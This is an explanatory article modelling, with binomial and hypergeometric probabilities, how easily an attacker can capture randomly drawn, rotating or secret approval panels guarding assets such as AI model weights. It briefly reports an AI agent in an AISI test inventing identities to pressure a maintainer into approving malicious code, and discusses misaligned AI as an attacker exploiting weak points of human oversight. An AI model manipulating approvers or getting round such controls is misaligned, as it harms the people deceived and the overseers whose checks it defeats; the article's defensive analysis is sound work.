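# How many approvers an attacker must win over: probability models of randomly drawn and rotating approval panels

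## What is the attacker trying to do, and what does the model count?

Under multi-party approval, an action goes ahead only if several people consent to it. Banks use it for large transfers, and software teams use it for changes to critical code. It works well against one careless or dishonest person, but less well against an attacker who sets out to win over enough of the approvers. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of the difference.

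Suppose a laboratory holds a restricted file, such as the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model). A lottery picks a panel of 5 approvers from 60 members of staff, and 3 of the 5 must consent before anyone may release the file. An attacker who wants the file released must therefore get three people on one panel to say yes. The attacker could be a rival's agent, a criminal who uses an AI system to write messages to the approvers, or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers never intended.

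In July 2026, an AI agent tried something like this on a smaller scale during a cybersecurity test at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. It invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI as saying it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

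### Notation and the base case

The pool is the $N$ staff from whom the lottery picks a panel of $n$. The threshold, $k$, is the number of approvals a release needs. In the base case, $N = 60$, $n = 5$ and $k = 3$.

A captured approver is someone who will approve what the attacker wants, whatever its merits. An approver who was bribed, blackmailed or sincerely convinced counts as captured, because the vote is the same in each case. An approach is one sustained attempt to persuade one person, which may mean weeks of conversation. In the simplest models the attacker approaches each person at most once, so any approaches budgeted beyond 60 would be wasted.

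| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | pool | everyone eligible to serve as an approver (60) |
| $n$ | panel | the approvers drawn for one decision or one term (5) |
| $k$ | threshold | the number of approvals an action needs (3) |
| $c$ | captured stock | the number of captured people in the pool at a given time |
| $B$ | budget | the number of approaches the attacker can make in the period |
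| $p$ | persuasion rate | the probability that an approach captures its target |
| $R$ | term | how long an approver serves before a replacement takes over |
| $G$, mean $g$ | grooming time | the time from first contact until capture |
| $L$ | duration of capture | the mean time a person stays captured |
| $d$ | report probability | the probability that an approach ends with the target reporting it |
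| $q$ | shared cause | the probability that one argument or event sways all approvers at once |

The examples below use $p = 0.2$, which is a round number, not a measurement. For comparison, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 18% of participants installed a harmless app when a human partner asked them to after a week of chat, and 46% did when the partner was an AI. Releasing a restricted file is a much bigger request than installing a harmless app.

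What the model counts is $X$, the number of captured approvers on the panel. If $X$ reaches $k$, the panel is captured. (An attacker who wanted to block a release would need $n - k + 1$ captured approvers, which in the base case is also 3.)

The probability of capture differs from the probability that the file gets out, because uncaptured approvers also make mistakes. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026), a study of panels that vote on whether to accept an answer, distinguishes control of a majority from manipulation of the outcome for this reason. Suppose the attacker has captured two of the five approvers, and each of the other three has a 5% chance of wrongly approving this request. The chance that at least one of them does so is $1 - 0.95^3$, about 14%, but the model counts that panel as safe. The capture probability therefore understates the danger for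 requests that look legitimate.

### Before the draw, after the draw, or continuously

The attacker's chance of controlling the panel depends on whether it chooses its targets before or after the lottery. Suppose it can capture exactly three people and never fails. If it waits for the lottery and captures three of the five winners, it controls the panel. If it has to choose three of the 60 people beforehand, the lottery must then draw all three, and the chance of that is $\frac{5}{60} \times \frac{4}{59} \times \frac{3}{58}$, or 1 in 3,422.

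Tao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *How Hard is Bribery in Elections with Randomly Selected Voters*, study persuasion before the draw. Their briber has a total budget $B$ and pays voters before a random process picks whose votes count. The lottery lowers the briber's odds but doesn't necessarily make planning harder. The paper shows that when every bribe costs the same and the candidate with the most votes wins, the briber's best plan is the same as it would be without a lottery.

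Cryptographers worry most about an attacker who persuades approvers after the draw. *Multi-party Quantum Computation*, a thesis on protocols among parties who do not trust each other, describes an attacker who waits until the participants have elected a small group and then corrupts its members. *Algorand* (2016), the design of a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly), centres on the same problem, since an attacker too weak to corrupt a third of all users can still corrupt every member of a small committee. Lago and colleagues give separate formulas for corruption of the pool and corruption of a panel already chosen, and they insist that anyone deploying such a system state which of the two they are considering.

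If approvers serve for a term, the calculation must include time, because an approver may be replaced before the attacker has won them over. In *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) call the period during which membership stays fixed an epoch, and they define "mild" corruption as an attack that takes a time $\tau$ to work, with the target honest until then. For human approvers, the epoch is the term and $\tau$ is the grooming time. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to make blockchains faster, lists regular replacement of committee members as one remedy, assuming that corruption takes time. If winning someone over takes four months and terms last three, an attacker who starts on the first day of a term can't finish before it ends. If the attacker learns who will serve two months before the term starts (a notice period of two months), it controls the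 approver for the last month.

*Pivot* (2026) is a cryptographic scheme in which several servers each hold a share of a secret key. When the membership changes, the new servers receive fresh shares and the old ones erase theirs, so an attacker cannot combine shares stolen before the change with shares stolen after it. Human panels have no equivalent of this erasure, which favours the attacker. Someone who steps down after capture returns to the pool still captured, and a later lottery may pick them again. The captured stock $c$ can therefore build up over several terms, although it falls when captured people change their minds, leave or get caught.

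### Two ways of counting

For persuasion after the draw the right tool is the binomial distribution, which gives the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. Picture a panel of three that decides by two approvals, with $p = 0.2$. There are three ways to capture exactly two of them, each with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$, which makes 9.6%. Capturing all three adds $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. The attacker's chance is 10.4%. In general, if the attacker approaches $m$ members of the panel,

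$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{m} \binom{m}{i} p^i (1-p)^{m-i},$$

where $\binom{m}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the $m$ give in.

For persuasion before the draw the right tool is the hypergeometric distribution, which covers drawing without replacement. Take a pool of five people, two of them captured, and a panel of two. Five people make ten possible pairs, and only one pair consists of the two captured people, so the chance of drawing both is 10%. Treating the two seats as independent, each with a 40% chance of going to a captured person, would give 16%. That answer is wrong because the first captured person to take a seat leaves only one behind for the other. With $c$ captured people in the pool,

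$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,c)} \frac{\binom{c}{i}\binom{N-c}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The numerator counts the panels with exactly $i$ captured members, and the denominator counts all possible panels (5,461,512 in the base case). *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) uses the same distribution because its system assigns computers to committees by a random shuffle, and no computer can fill two places.

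The gap between the two distributions shrinks as the pool grows. If the captured share stays at 40% but the pool grows to 60, with 24 people captured, the chance that both members of a two-person panel are captured rises from 10% to 15.6%, close to the binomial's 16%. *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023) gives the usual rule that the binomial is a good approximation when the committee is small and both the network and the number of bad members are large.

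The distribution of captured members also depends on how the lottery works. Tao and colleagues distinguish a draw that fixes the size of the committee from one that admits each voter independently with the same probability. Under independent admission, the number of captured members is exactly binomial, but the size of the committee varies from draw to draw. The base case fixes the panel at five, so the number of captured members follows a hypergeometric distribution.

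If an attacker approaches people in the pool before the draw, chance determines both how many approaches succeed and how many of the captured people are drawn. With 20 approaches that each succeed with probability $p = 0.2$, the attacker captures 4 people on average. A panel of 5 drawn from the pool of 60 then includes an average of $5 \times 4/60 = 1/3$ captured approvers, but the attacker needs 3.

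### What holds the attacker back

The budget $B$ is set by the tightest of several limits. Suppose an attacker has enough time for 20 approaches and enough money for 40, but can contact only 15 of the staff. Then $B = 15$. If using an AI system raises the time limit from 20 approaches to 2,000, $B$ is still 15.

The obvious limit on manipulating people one at a time used to be the hours of attention it took. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, frauds in which a worker builds affection by text message before a manager steers the victim into a fake investment. Each worker runs dozens of conversations at once. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust, and because trust takes weeks or months to build, they dropped unpromising targets early. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in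 a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they hit from attacks that take effort for each person. An attacker who must make that effort for each person can reach only a few people and does better to choose valuable ones, such as an approver for a restricted file.

AI reduces some of the work of persuading people individually. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), on AI systems that waste scammers' time by playing along, cites earlier work in which such systems handled large numbers of fraudulent conversations at once. Gressel and colleagues also found criminal pilot schemes in which one worker used a language model to answer several victims at once, though senior humans still made the final request for money.

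An AI attacker may not save much labor on a pool of 60. If one worker can manage dozens of chats, two or three could already cover the whole staff. The AI's advantage is more likely that it can study all 60 people and keep up a separate, well-informed conversation with each for months.

The other limits stay roughly the same. More conversations do not create more approvers, open an internal channel that takes no messages from outsiders, or lower the price of a bribe. The defence in *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) depends entirely on money. An outsider pays members to approve a project, and the panel grows until paying them is no longer worthwhile. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* likewise describes online criminals as people with finite gains and real costs who must expect a profit. Running the AI also costs money, and in interviews from late 2024 into 2025,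 scam insiders named cost as the main barrier to full automation because trafficked labour was still cheaper. An attacker who wants one priceless file may care less about profit but still needs the money. The risk of being reported increases with scale, since every extra conversation adds someone who may raise the alarm.

### Four simplifying assumptions

The formulas use one persuasion rate for everybody. This causes little error if the attacker cannot tell easy targets from hard ones, because then only the average rate matters. Scam workers often can tell, because they collect a target's job, family background and daily schedule in the first few conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue. Variation can also help the defender. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, every member has a veto, so the outsider has to satisfy the hardest one. Where it takes nine identical experts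 to make bribery pointless, three are enough if their corruptibility follows an exponential distribution with the same average. A 3-of-5 rule loses much of that advantage because the attacker can ignore the two hardest members.

The formulas also treat approvers as independent, so capturing one does not make it easier to capture the next. But one good argument or forged emergency could sway all five. Lago and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, and human colleagues who share an office and a manager may not be much more independent.

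An honest lottery is also an assumption, and Tao and colleagues state explicitly that their briber cannot manipulate the draw. If the attacker with three captured people and a 1-in-3,422 chance could secretly rerun the lottery, they would need 3,422 reruns on average to succeed, which a computer could do almost instantly.

Finally, approvers in these formulas behave the same way whatever the size of the panel. Name-Correa and Yildirim give a reason to doubt this. In their model, when checking a project takes effort, only one committee member checks it, and the rest approve and leave the decision to that member, who can still veto a bad project. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one member could not veto the request, so the four who approved on trust would be enough to pass it, and the attacker would not have to capture anyone.

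## How likely is a random panel to be captured when part of the pool is already won over?

Suppose the attacker has already won over six of the 60 people in the pool when the lottery picks the panel of five. (The number it can win over and keep depends on how long grooming takes and how long approvers serve.) The attacker controls the panel if at least three of its six people get seats.

The hypergeometric formula counts the panels with at least three captured approvers. There are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to choose three captured approvers and $\binom{54}{2} = 1{,}431$ ways to fill the other two seats from the remaining 54 people, so 28,620 panels have exactly three. Another $15 \times 54 = 810$ panels have four, and 6 have five. The total is 29,436 panels out of 5,461,512, so the attacker's chance is 0.54%, or about 1 in 186.

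The same count for a smaller and a larger pool, again with six people captured:

| Pool | Possible panels | With 3 captured | With 4 | With 5 | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 142,506 | 5,520 | 360 | 6 | 4.1% |
| 60 | 5,461,512 | 28,620 | 810 | 6 | 0.54% |
| 120 | 190,578,024 | 128,820 | 1,710 | 6 | 0.068% |

The risk climbs steeply as the attacker captures more people. In the pool of 60, capturing twelve people gives the attacker a 5.0% chance of controlling the panel, capturing twenty gives a 20% chance, and capturing thirty gives exactly 50%. An attacker who could wait until the panel was drawn would need to capture only three people.

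Because the curve is so steep, putting the average number of captured people into the formula understates the risk. An attacker who makes 20 approaches with a 20% success rate captures four people on average, and $c = 4$ gives a risk of 0.11%. But the attacker might capture two people or eight, and the higher counts raise the risk more than the lower counts reduce it. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the risk is 0.24%, more than double. *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* also shows that, in simulated networks split into committees, failure was more likely when the number of hostile computers varied around an average than when it was fixed at that average.

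### What a larger pool buys

In the table, each doubling of the pool divides the risk by nearly 8. To see why, take any three of the captured people. The chance that the lottery seats all three is

$$\frac{5}{N} \times \frac{4}{N-1} \times \frac{3}{N-2}.$$

Doubling $N$ roughly halves each of the three fractions, so the product falls by a factor of about $2^3$. With a threshold of $k$ there are $k$ fractions, and the factor is about $2^k$. (The actual ratios in the table are 7.7 and 7.9.)

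Enlarging the pool lowers the risk of capture only if the attacker still holds the same six people. If the attacker always holds a tenth of the pool, enlarging it raises the risk slightly, from 0.25% with 3 captured people in 30 to 0.54% with 6 in 60 and 0.70% with 12 in 120. The risk approaches the binomial value of 0.86% as the pool grows.

An attacker who can approach everyone in the pool is in the second situation. If each approach succeeds with probability 0.2, each of the five people drawn has a 20% chance of being captured, and the attacker controls 5.8% of panels whether the pool has 60 people or 6,000. A larger pool helps only if something, such as limited money or limited access to staff, keeps the attacker from approaching everyone.

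Most real cases will fall between the two. Suppose a laboratory doubles its pool from 60 to 120 and the attacker keeps its original six. The larger pool is still safer if the attacker captures up to five of the newcomers (eleven captured people in 120 give 0.53%), but capturing a sixth makes it riskier than the original pool. Sixty newcomers with less training or weaker loyalty could easily include six who give in.

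The $N$ in the formula counts only the people the lottery could actually pick, who may be fewer than those on the official list. If half of the 60 are always travelling or excused, and the attacker knows which half, it will concentrate on the other 30. If it captures six of them, it has a 4.1% chance of capturing the panel.

### How large must the pool be?

A simple upper bound avoids adding up the terms:

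$$P(X \ge k) \le \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Counting groups of three gives an estimate of the chance of capture. A pool of 60 contains 34,220 trios and a panel of five contains 10, so the lottery seats any particular trio with probability 10/34,220. The six captured people form 20 trios, any of which could control the panel. Adding up their chances gives 200/34,220, or 0.58%. This is slightly above the true 0.54% because the sum counts a panel with four captured approvers four times, once for each captured trio it contains.

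To find the pool needed for a target risk $\varepsilon$, turn the inequality round:

$$\binom{N}{k} \ge \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{c}{k}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For six captured people and a target of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 200,000. A pool of 107 contains 198,485 trios, which is just too few, and a pool of 108 contains 204,156, so the bound gives $N = 108$. The exact formula gives 106, two fewer.

The next table gives the pool size from the bound for a panel of five and a threshold of three. The last row uses $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million), a common target in blockchain design.

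| Target risk per draw | 3 captured | 6 captured | 12 captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 51 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 41 | 108 | 238 |
| 0.01% | 86 | 230 | 511 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 399 | 1,081 | 2,402 |

Cutting the risk tenfold takes a pool a little over twice as large, since the cube root of 10 is about 2.15. The table's weak point is its column heading, the number of captured people, which the defender does not know. If a laboratory builds a pool of 108 expecting six captured people and there are twelve, the risk is 0.94%, roughly ten times what it intended.

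### How blockchain designers size committees

Blockchain designers use the same formula, but usually take the pool as given and adjust the committee's size. They also assume the attacker holds a fixed share of the pool. That makes sense for a network anyone can join, since an attacker can add machines as the network grows.

*Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* gives the clearest numbers, for a target failure probability of at most $2^{-20}$ per committee. If a committee works correctly as long as fewer than half its members are hostile, it needs 27 members when an eighth of all computers are hostile and about 80 when a quarter are. But many protocols fail once a third of the members are hostile, because a hostile computer can send contradictory messages to different members. With a quarter of all computers hostile, such a protocol needs a committee of more than 600. The system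 described in the paper needs only about 80 because special hardware prevents contradictory messages.

The increase from 80 to 600 comes from the narrower safety margin. With a quarter of the pool hostile, a committee that fails at a half has a margin of 25 percentage points, and one that fails at a third has about 8. Random variation in the hostile share shrinks with the square root of the committee's size, so a margin one third as wide requires roughly nine times as many members.

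Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018) use the binomial distribution as an approximation in *Biscotti*, a system in which many computers train a machine-learning model together without sharing their data. They treat it as a deliberate overestimate of the risk, because it allows one computer to take two seats. By this formula, if an attacker holds 30% of the stake (the contributions that determine each computer's chance of selection), a panel of 26 keeps the risk below 1% in a network of any size. But their prototype used three verifiers by default, for which the same formula gives a risk of 21.6%.

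*Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a random sample differs from the population by more than a given amount. For a single committee, its rule comes to $n \ge 18 \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or 250 members for a target failure probability of $2^{-20}$. The inequality gives the factor of 18 when a third of the pool is hostile and a committee fails once half its members are hostile.

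These shortcuts need checking against the exact formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain*, consider 4,000 computers of which 1,333 are hostile, and report that a committee of 240 has a hostile majority with probability below $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$. That figure agrees with the exact formula. But they also offer an upper bound, $e^{-n/12}$, which for 240 members comes to $2 \times 10^{-9}$, less than a tenth of the exact probability. It therefore can't be an upper bound, and the 12 should be about 17.

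For small panels, the exponential bounds overstate the risk. One from *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* gives 2.3% for the base case, over four times the true risk, so the bound from counting trios is much better there. But the exponential form explains why large committees are practical for machines. The paper shows that the required size grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so cutting the failure risk from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the committee.

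Enlarging the panel does not remove the risk of capture when the attacker's share of the pool is close to the threshold. *Accord* (2026), a design for randomly drawn juries that settle disputes on a blockchain, calculates that an attacker who holds 40% of the pool has a 35% chance of winning a majority on a three-seat panel and still has about a 13% chance with 31 seats. Lago and colleagues make a related point about panels whose honest members sometimes disagree. If a fifth of the pool is captured and votes the wrong way, even a very large panel needs at least 62.5% of its honest members to vote correctly, because 62.5% of the remaining four fifths is half the votes.

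The calculation also has to cover the people who make the decision. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, sets a minimum committee size of 128 because a hostile two-thirds majority is then extremely unlikely. *Wonderboom* (2026) argues that an attacker may not need that majority. On average, only 16 of the 128 members act as representatives who collect the others' votes, and if no representative is honest, they can leave out honest votes. If a third of the pool is hostile, the paper estimates that a given committee has about a 1.45 in 100,000 chance of having no honest representative. Ethereum forms at least 460,800 committees a day, so at least one would have no honest representative on 99.87% of days.

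A human panel has the same problem if four members follow a lead reviewer's recommendation. With six captured people in a pool of 60, the chance that the lead is captured is 10%, compared with a 0.54% chance of a captured panel when members decide independently.

### Why human panels cannot match these numbers

The committee of 80 is larger than the whole pool of 60. Suppose the attacker holds a quarter of that pool, 15 people, and the panel decides by majority. The attacker captures a panel of five 9.4% of the time. With a panel of 29, the risk is about 1.5 in a million, just over the $2^{-20}$ target. At 31 the risk drops to zero because a majority then takes 16 people and the attacker has only 15. To meet the target, the laboratory has to put half of its pool on every panel. *QScale* (2025) finds something similar for networks of 500 and 1,000 computers, where a fixed committee must be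 nearly as large as the whole network to make a safety failure unlikely enough.

Enlarging the pool instead is no easier. With a panel of five and six captured people, meeting the target requires a pool of 1,081 people, each with clearance to handle the request and enough knowledge to judge it. Even with three captured people, the fewest who can control the panel, the pool must have 399. A network can add thousands of computers to check transactions because they all follow the same rules, but a laboratory may have only a few dozen people who can tell a sound reason for releasing model weights from a bad one.

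A laboratory probably doesn't need a risk as low as one in a million. Blockchains have such strict targets partly because they draw so many committees. A laboratory that draws four panels a year, each with a 0.1% risk of capture, would expect one captured panel in 250 years. At the base case's 0.54%, it would expect one in about 46 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the panel protects. For a file that no one can recall once it has leaked, 46 years is not very long. Both figures hold only if the attacker never wins over more than six people.

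### Does the lottery make the attack harder to plan?

So far we have assumed the attacker already has six people on its side, but it must first choose whom to pursue. In the bribery problem that Tao and colleagues study, every voter has a price and a ranking of the candidates, and the briber can rewrite the ranking of anyone it pays. The briber spends its budget to maximise its favourite's chance of winning.

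When all prices are equal and the candidate with the most votes wins, the briber's best plan, with or without a lottery, is greedy. The briber buys one supporter of the rival with the most supporters, and repeats this until the money runs out. The proof shows that if a plan leaves one rival with at least two more supporters than another, replacing a bribe to one of the weaker rival's supporters with a bribe to one of the stronger's always improves the favourite's chance.

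An approval panel can only approve or refuse, so the attacker can buy any of the people who would refuse. Everyone in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, so the probability of capture depends only on how many people the attacker has won over. If prices differ, the attacker should start with the cheapest.

For any small, fixed number of candidates, Tao and colleagues' method finds the best plan by checking every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings. Two candidates can be ranked in two ways, so 60 voters can be divided in at most about $60^2 = 3{,}600$ ways. With three candidates there are six rankings, and the limit is about $60^6$, or 47 billion. Tao and colleagues conclude that lotteries "do not help much when there are few candidates".

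The problem becomes very hard with many candidates and more complicated scoring rules. Under some of these rules, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do. But the proof starts from the case where every voter is certain to be selected, so the difficulty comes from the ballot and would exist without a lottery.

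Their model selects each voter independently and counts a tie as a win for the briber, which matters for small panels. If each of 60 people has a 1-in-12 chance of selection, the panel averages five members, but 0.54% of the time nobody is selected and the briber wins the 0–0 tie. The briber cannot win this way against a fixed panel of five that needs three approvals.

The lottery still cuts the odds of capture to 1 in 186 for an attacker who has won over six people. But a laboratory should assume that the attacker will find the best plan, and when there are two options, that is to buy the cheapest people. Enlarging the pool can therefore raise the risk. Suppose the attacker can afford six people at the current price, and the laboratory adds 60 newcomers who cost half as much to win over. The same money now buys twelve of them, and the risk rises from 0.54% to 0.70%, even though the pool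 has doubled.

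## How much does it matter that the attacker cannot see who was drawn?

Suppose the lottery runs first this time, and each approach succeeds with probability 0.3. If the laboratory publishes the five names, the attacker approaches those five people and ignores everyone else. It needs at least three successes in five tries, and the binomial formula gives

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 = 16.3\%.$$

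If the laboratory keeps the names secret, the attacker has to pick its five targets blindly from the 60. The chance that three or more of them are on the panel is 0.28%, and at least three of those must then give in. The chance of both is 0.008%, or about 1 in 12,900. With the same five approaches, the attacker is about 2,100 times less likely to succeed than if it knew the names.

That enormous advantage shrinks as the attacker makes more approaches:

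| Approaches | Known panel | Hidden panel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.0008% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.008% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 16.3% | 0.78% |
| 40 | 16.3% | 5.7% |
| 60 | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The middle column stops rising at five approaches because the attacker has then approached every panel member. In the right-hand column, each doubling of the number of approaches from 5 to 40 multiplies the attacker's chance by between seven and twelve, because the people approached must happen to include three panel members.

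Twenty approaches, each with a 0.3 chance of success, capture six people on average, but the risk is 0.78%, compared with 0.54% for exactly six, again because the number captured varies around the average. Suppose the attacker captured four people half the time and eight the other half. Four people contain 4 possible trios and eight contain 56, so the average is 30 trios, compared with 20 for exactly six people. The risk rises with the number of trios, from 0.11% with four captured to 1.43% with eight, and averages 0.77%. The actual number captured can take more than two values, but the resulting risk is almost the same, at 0.78%.

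### The most that secrecy can do

The last row of the table is exact. An attacker who approaches all 60 people has approached every member of the panel, and each of the five gives in with probability 0.3, just as with a published list. The lottery therefore doesn't affect the result, as in the earlier case of an attacker who could reach the whole pool.

Hiding the draw therefore raises the number of approaches needed for a 16.3% chance of success from five to 60, a factor of $N/n = 12$. The factor is slightly smaller for attackers who accept a lower chance. Three approaches to a known panel give a 2.7% chance, and matching that against a hidden panel takes 31 approaches, about ten times as many. Four approaches give 8.4%, and matching that takes 47.

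The factor can exceed $N/n$ when persuasion is nearly certain to work. An attacker who never fails needs only three approaches to win a known panel, but 58 to be sure of winning a hidden one, which is more than 19 times as many. With 58 approaches, even if both people it skips are on the panel, it has still won the three it needs. The factor cannot exceed $N/k$, or 20, because a known panel never takes fewer than $k$ approaches and a hidden one never takes more than $N$.

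How much a factor of 12 hinders an attacker depends on how much effort it takes to approach each person. It probably makes the attack impossible for one person who grooms targets by hand over several months. For an AI system that can keep up 60 conversations at once, it may add little difficulty beyond the risk that 60 people, instead of five, have the chance to report it.

A larger pool raises the factor and a larger panel lowers it. With a panel of five drawn from a pool of 120, the attacker has to do 24 times the work. With a panel of ten drawn from a pool of 60, it has to do only six times the work, although a panel of ten may have other advantages.

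Secrecy also doesn't help against the weakest attackers. An attacker who can win over at most two people can't capture a 3-of-5 panel even if they know who is on it. So hiding the draw helps against attackers who can win over at least three people but not everybody. Many plausible attackers fall in that range, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that all of them do.

### When the attacker has to pay

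So far, the attacker has had a fixed number of approaches. Name-Correa and Yildirim instead let the attacker choose how much to spend, and ask when it would spend nothing.

In the model, an outsider earns $v$ if a panel approves its project. The project's value to society, $s$, is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-S$ and $S$. Every expert on the panel knows $s$ exactly, but the outsider doesn't. The outsider may promise each expert a bribe $b$, payable only if the project passes. An expert approves whenever $s + \alpha b > 0$, where $\alpha$ measures how corruptible that expert is. Each expert's $\alpha$ is private, and the average is $\mu$.

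Without bribery, the best panel has one member. All the experts see the same facts and want the same outcome, so a second expert takes up somebody's time and adds no information. Any further members are there purely to make bribery expensive. (This is a deliberate simplification. Most theories of committees start from the idea that members know different things.)

A single expert approves with average probability $(S + \mu b)/2S$, as long as the bribe is small, so the outsider's expected profit is

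$$\frac{S + \mu b}{2S}\,(v - b).$$

Raising the bribe slightly above zero increases this profit unless $\mu \le S/v$. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's worked example, $\mu = 25$ and $v/S = 1$, so for a lone expert whose name is public, $\mu$ is 25 times the largest value at which a small bribe would not increase the profit.

Adding members who each hold a veto helps in two ways. The outsider has to divide its money among all of them, which is the size effect. It also has to satisfy the least corruptible member, who is likely to be more stubborn on a larger panel (the composition effect). If $\mu_n$ is the expected corruptibility of the least corruptible of $n$ experts, the outsider stops bribing when

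$$\frac{\mu_n}{n} \le \frac{S}{v}.$$

The example uses an exponential distribution of corruptibility, for which $\mu_n = \mu/n$. The left-hand side is then $25/n^2$. Four members give 1.56, which is too high, and five give exactly 1. The principal, who appoints the panel, therefore needs five members if their names are public.

Now hide the names. The outsider can no longer direct its money to the right people, and the condition becomes

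$$\frac{\mu_n}{N} \le \frac{S}{v}.$$

The only change is that $N$ replaces $n$ in the denominator, so secrecy makes the panel harder to bribe by a factor of $N/n$, as in the persuasion model. This is again because an outsider who doesn't know the names can always pay everyone. With one anonymous expert, the left-hand side is $25/N$, so one expert is enough once the pool reaches 25.

### Why announce the size but not the names?

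Revealing as little as possible isn't always best for the principal, because complete secrecy creates a problem of trust in a smaller pool. Suppose the pool has 20 people and the principal appoints two anonymous experts, which is enough to stop the bribes. With nobody offering bribes, the second expert seems unnecessary, and the principal can secretly drop them. The outsider anticipates this and starts bribing again.

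Name-Correa and Yildirim show that this ends in an uneasy balance. The principal sometimes appoints one expert and sometimes two, and the outsider pays small bribes to the whole pool. Announcing the size removes the temptation to cut it, while keeping the names secret still forces the outsider to spread its money. The panel sizes in their example are:

| Pool | Names and size public | Only size public | Nothing public |
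|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5, some bribery |
| 7–8 | 5 | 4 | 3 or 4, some bribery |
| 9–12 | 5 | 3 | 2 or 3, some bribery |
| 13–24 | 5 | 2 | 1 or 2, some bribery |
| 25 or more | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If announcing only the size isn't an option, the principal does better to publish everything when the pool has fewer than nine people and nothing when it has nine or more.

All of this depends on the outsider believing the announcement. A laboratory can make it believable by using software that releases the file only if three of the five panel members approve. A manager's promise is weaker, because nobody outside can check how many anonymous reviewers the manager consulted.

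Figure skating adopted a similar hidden draw after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Fourteen judges gave marks, and a computer randomly chose seven of them to count. Anyone who wanted to fix the result knew how many marks would count but not whose. By the $N/n$ rule, this only doubled the number of judges they had to bribe, because the pool was just twice the size of the panel.

### How far the bribery results carry over

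Name-Correa and Yildirim's result that one anonymous expert is enough applies to a laboratory only under narrow conditions. The most important is that the outsider doesn't know whether its project is good. In their setup, half of all projects pass on their merits, so a bribe is often wasted. Someone who wants to steal model weights doesn't meet this condition, because they know an honest panel would refuse.

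The paper also covers an outsider who knows that the project is bad. This outsider will always offer bribes, because without them it is certain to lose. If the outsider can find out for free, the best panel is the entire pool, which reduces bribery but does not eliminate it.

Suppose the names of the example's five panel members are public and the project is halfway to the worst possible ($s = -S/2$). By their formulas, the informed outsider's best plan is to offer each member a tenth of its prize. Each member accepts with probability 82%, so all five accept 37% of the time. If the panel is instead a single anonymous expert from a pool of 25, the outsider offers all 25 people a fiftieth of the prize each, which comes to the same total, and again succeeds 37% of the time.

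Threats are also harder to deter than bribes, because an outsider pays a bribe when it gets its way but carries out a threat only when it doesn't. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that the ability to make threats worth $T$ has the same effect on the required panel size as raising the outsider's prize from $v$ to $v + T$. If $T$ equals the original prize, the public panel in the example has to grow from five members to eight.

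Making approvers justify their votes has the opposite effect. If having to defend a bad approval is three times as bad for a member as the harm the project does, the public panel can shrink from five members to three. Requiring justifications works well with secrecy as long as the written reasons don't reveal their authors.

Name-Correa and Yildirim also point out that if a panel needing $k$ approvals deters bribery, so does a panel of only $k$ members who must all agree. In the base case, the fourth and fifth approvers therefore don't raise the cost of a bribe.

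But the biggest difference is that Name-Correa and Yildirim model payments, not persuasion. Bribing the whole pool fails in their example because the outsider has to pay everyone it promised to pay. An attacker who relies on persuasion owes nothing afterwards. With a single anonymous approver in a pool of 60, their uninformed outsider gives up, but an attacker who can talk to all 60 people wins over that approver 30% of the time, exactly as if the name had been public. A laboratory that worries about persuasion shouldn't use secrecy as a reason to shrink the panel.

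### How Algorand hides its committees

A panel is hard to keep secret if somebody has to draw up a list of its members. *Algorand* avoids the list by having each user's computer work out whether that user is on the committee. The computer feeds a secret key and some public data from the blockchain into a verifiable random function, and the random-looking output determines whether the user is selected. The function also produces a short proof of the result that anyone can check. Nobody can compute the result without the secret key, so other people cannot tell that a user is on the committee until that user acts.

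The member then sends a single message containing both the vote and the proof of selection. This reveals the member's identity, but the vote has already been sent and a different committee carries out the next step, so an attacker who reacts to the message reaches a member who has already finished the job.

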